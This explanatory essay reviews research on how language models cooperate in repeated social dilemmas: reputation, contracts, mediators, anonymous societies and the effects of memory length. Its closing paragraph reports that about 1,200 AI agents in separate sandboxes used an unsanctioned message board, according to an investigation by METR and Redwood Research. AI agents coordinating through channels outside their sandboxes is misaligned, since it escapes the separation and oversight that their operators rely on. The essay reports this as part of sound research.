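The proof shows that cooperation can be stable once agents expect it, but universal defection is stable too. Several models started close to defection. In the first round with reputation, before any agent had a record, all models except the two versions of Gemini defected at least half the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

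The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This looks like the opposite of reciprocity, but timing could explain part of it, because many agents would already have met defectors by the time their partners had a record.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, cooperation fell as the chance of another round rose. It was 54 per cent when that chance was 70 per cent, 41 per cent at 80 and 32 per cent at 90. A longer future should instead strengthen the effect of reputation, because a bad record then does an agent more harm. The pattern was less regular with the richer records.

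In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that reputation may be harder for models to use because they have to interpret a history and work out what it predicts. The models also had no way to agree on a norm for judging one another, so a different version of reputation might work much better.

It is unclear whether selection would help. When Tewolde and colleagues let models spread according to their earnings, the score for repetition rose from 0.587 to 0.992. They could not do the same for reputation, because the calculation requires a separate payoff for every combination of models. But the earnings in the public goods game are a bad sign. With the richer records, the two versions of Gemini earned 0.95 and 0.99 points per round, less than the 1 point they would have earned had nobody contributed. Qwen3-30B earned 1.15. Since the Gemini models contributed more readily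 at the start, others were probably exploiting them.

### Agreements between strangers

Mediation and contracts do not depend on the past, so neither kind of reset should weaken them. Each player proposed a mediator or contract, and the players then voted and played one game under the winning proposal.

Suppose a contract in the prisoner's dilemma requires each player to give 2 points to a partner who cooperates. A player whose partner cooperates would normally earn 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Under the contract, a player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does.

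A mediator can achieve something similar by cooperating for both players if both delegate, and defecting for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns a player less than defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.

These arrangements rely on enforcement instead of memory. Some institution has to collect the payments or carry out the mediator's plan, and it has to survive when groups mix. The payments must also be possible. Bacteria cannot make contracts, and people cannot always compensate one another for a loss.

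### Steady cooperation or insensitivity?

People cooperate much less when their partners change. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment in which people played 100 rounds with b = 3 and c = 1. The players cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent of the time when partners changed.

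Gao and Raffo gave the same game to five small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, both with a fixed partner and with changing partners. Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed, and Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

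A model that cooperates with everyone might be a robust cooperator or might be ignoring its situation. These figures don't show which, partly because some of the models hardly ever met a defector. Qwen, for example, earned 3 points in every round, which is possible only if its partner cooperated every time too.

Another possible explanation for Phi's increase is that it was responding to a more cooperative partner. A player starts each round with 1 point, gains 3 if its partner cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Phi's totals of 177 and 248 points therefore imply that its partner cooperated about a third of the time in the fixed condition and about two thirds of the time in the changing one.

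The experiment changed the agents' memory as well as their partners. With a fixed partner, both agents remembered earlier rounds. When partners changed, one agent was told in its prompt that its opponent would keep changing and was given no history with a particular opponent, while the opponent had no memory at all. The people in the original experiment kept their memories when their partners changed, so the comparison with them is loose. There also appears to have been only one run per model and condition.

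A better test of robust cooperation is how an agent treats a partner who exploits it. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had models play 30-round games against programmed opponents, some generous and some extortionate. Llama 3.1 8B, which Gao and Raffo also tested, cooperated 12 percentage points more often with the extortionate opponents than with the generous ones. It was also 28 points more likely to cooperate after an opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Jung and colleagues call this pattern "passive compliance". For this model at least, insensitivity seems the better explanation.

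By contrast, Qwen3-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, cooperated 53 points more often with generous opponents. It was 93 points less likely to cooperate after an opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated.

### Anonymous societies

Jung and colleagues also built societies of five agents. In each episode, every agent plays a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. Agents see the moves of the current match and a record of earlier episodes, but the record is anonymous, so they can't connect a partner with anything in it. They also know when each match will end, which gives them a reason to defect near the end.

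All five agents in a society are copies of one model. Depending on the society, none, two or all five are steadfast cooperators, whose prompt tells them to cooperate by default, to retaliate only briefly and not to defect just because the match is ending. The table shows changes in cooperation in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary agents, when two of the five are steadfast instead of none | Steadfast agents, when two of the five are steadfast instead of all |
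|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +14.2 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (reasoning) | +11.8 | −19.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B (reasoning) | +0.9 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no reasoning training) | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B (no reasoning training) | −8.9 | −23.5 |

Adding two steadfast cooperators made the ordinary agents more cooperative in two of the three reasoning models and less cooperative in both other models. In Gemma's society, ordinary agents also began to defect almost three rounds earlier. Passive compliance can explain why a model fails to punish defectors, but not why it would cooperate less when others are more forgiving. Perhaps defecting carried less risk for these agents, though the study does not test this.

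The increases for Qwen and DeepSeek could come entirely from matches with steadfast partners, so they don't show that cooperation spread through the society. Half of an ordinary agent's matches were with steadfast partners, and the figures combine all its matches. If Qwen's agents had changed only towards steadfast partners, their cooperation in those matches would have risen by 28 points, which would be ordinary reciprocity within a match. To show that anonymous memory carries cooperation beyond those matches, the researchers would have to report the matches between ordinary agents separately.

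In a separate test with single games, the models could see a stranger's reputation as a score from −5 to 5, along with the recent moves behind it. Reasoning models' cooperation rate was 53 percentage points higher with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the difference for other models was 37 percentage points. A score is much simpler than the histories in CoopEval, so this result supports Tewolde's suggestion that those histories were hard to use. The test shows that models can use a reputation, but it doesn't show that reputation would keep a society cooperative, because the researchers made up the strangers' records.

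Jung and colleagues found that the reasoning models often defected because they considered only the current round. Qwen3-8B, for example, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate and then calculated that defecting would earn more, without accounting for how the partner would respond later. A one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total widened Qwen's gap between generous and extortionate opponents from 53 to 80 points. Llama showed no such improvement.

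### A longer memory of the same partner

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, kept partners together and varied only how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. Copies of the same model played one of the four games from CoopEval for up to 500 rounds, knowing that another round was very likely. The researchers tested seven open models. These examples show how differently the models responded:

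| Model and game | No rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

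Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small. Mistral 7B's cooperation rate in the trust game, for example, fell from 38 per cent with two visible rounds to 35 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed high.

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to past defections that remain in view. When agents see only the last two rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation remove all record of earlier defections, so the agents forgive whether or not they are inclined to. With 80 rounds in view, the first defection and the retaliation that followed it stay in the prompt long afterwards, giving the model many more reasons to distrust its partner.

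The paper's best evidence comes from a trust game in which invented rounds of mutual cooperation replaced 78 of the 80 rounds that agents could see. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content of the history mattered and not just its length. When agents that saw 80 rounds were paired with agents that saw two, those with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 points for Llama 4 Scout.

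Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when it gave only its move, but in 7 per cent of rounds when it had to reason first. Reasoning sometimes helped, though. When Gemma 3 12B could see 80 rounds of the public goods game, it contributed about half the time with reasoning and almost never without it.

The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, and from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game, which it had not trained on. They chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation, so it is unclear whether the model learned to think ahead or mostly learned to cooperate. Because it played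 against copies of itself, the results don't show whether it would still cooperate with a partner that exploited it.

These findings are compatible with CoopEval, where the number of visible rounds made little difference to the effect of repetition. That comparison covered only two to four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which history length did not affect most of Liu and colleagues' models. The findings also do not show that memory harms reciprocity in general. In Nowak's simulations, strategies that remembered two rounds did better than those that remembered one, but selection had shaped how they used their memory.

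### Clearing memory when groups mix

Most models rarely cooperated when they could see no history, but an agent whose memory is cleared at each pooling can still expect its next moves to be remembered. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds when it could never see the past. When it could see one past round, it cooperated in every round, including the first, when there was no history to see. Clearing memory once could therefore end mutual defection without removing the reason to cooperate.

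Changing partners might also end a quarrel, but only if agents do not hold their old partners' behaviour against new ones. SODE's anonymous record could lead agents to distrust new partners in this way. In CoopEval, a visible history of retaliation could make an agent look like a defector.

None of these studies keeps groups together for a while and then mixes them. In CoopEval's reputation games, agents change partners after every round, and in SODE the same five agents all play one another in every episode. Liu and colleagues' long games would be a good starting point for a test. Researchers could let groups play until cooperation declines, then change the partners, clear the memories, do both or do neither. If new partners restored cooperation while memories stayed intact, agents must have distrusted their particular partners. If only clearing memories worked, agents must have carried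 their distrust from one partner to the next.

Such a test would also need groups that really are separate, which putting agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, according to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research that Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.
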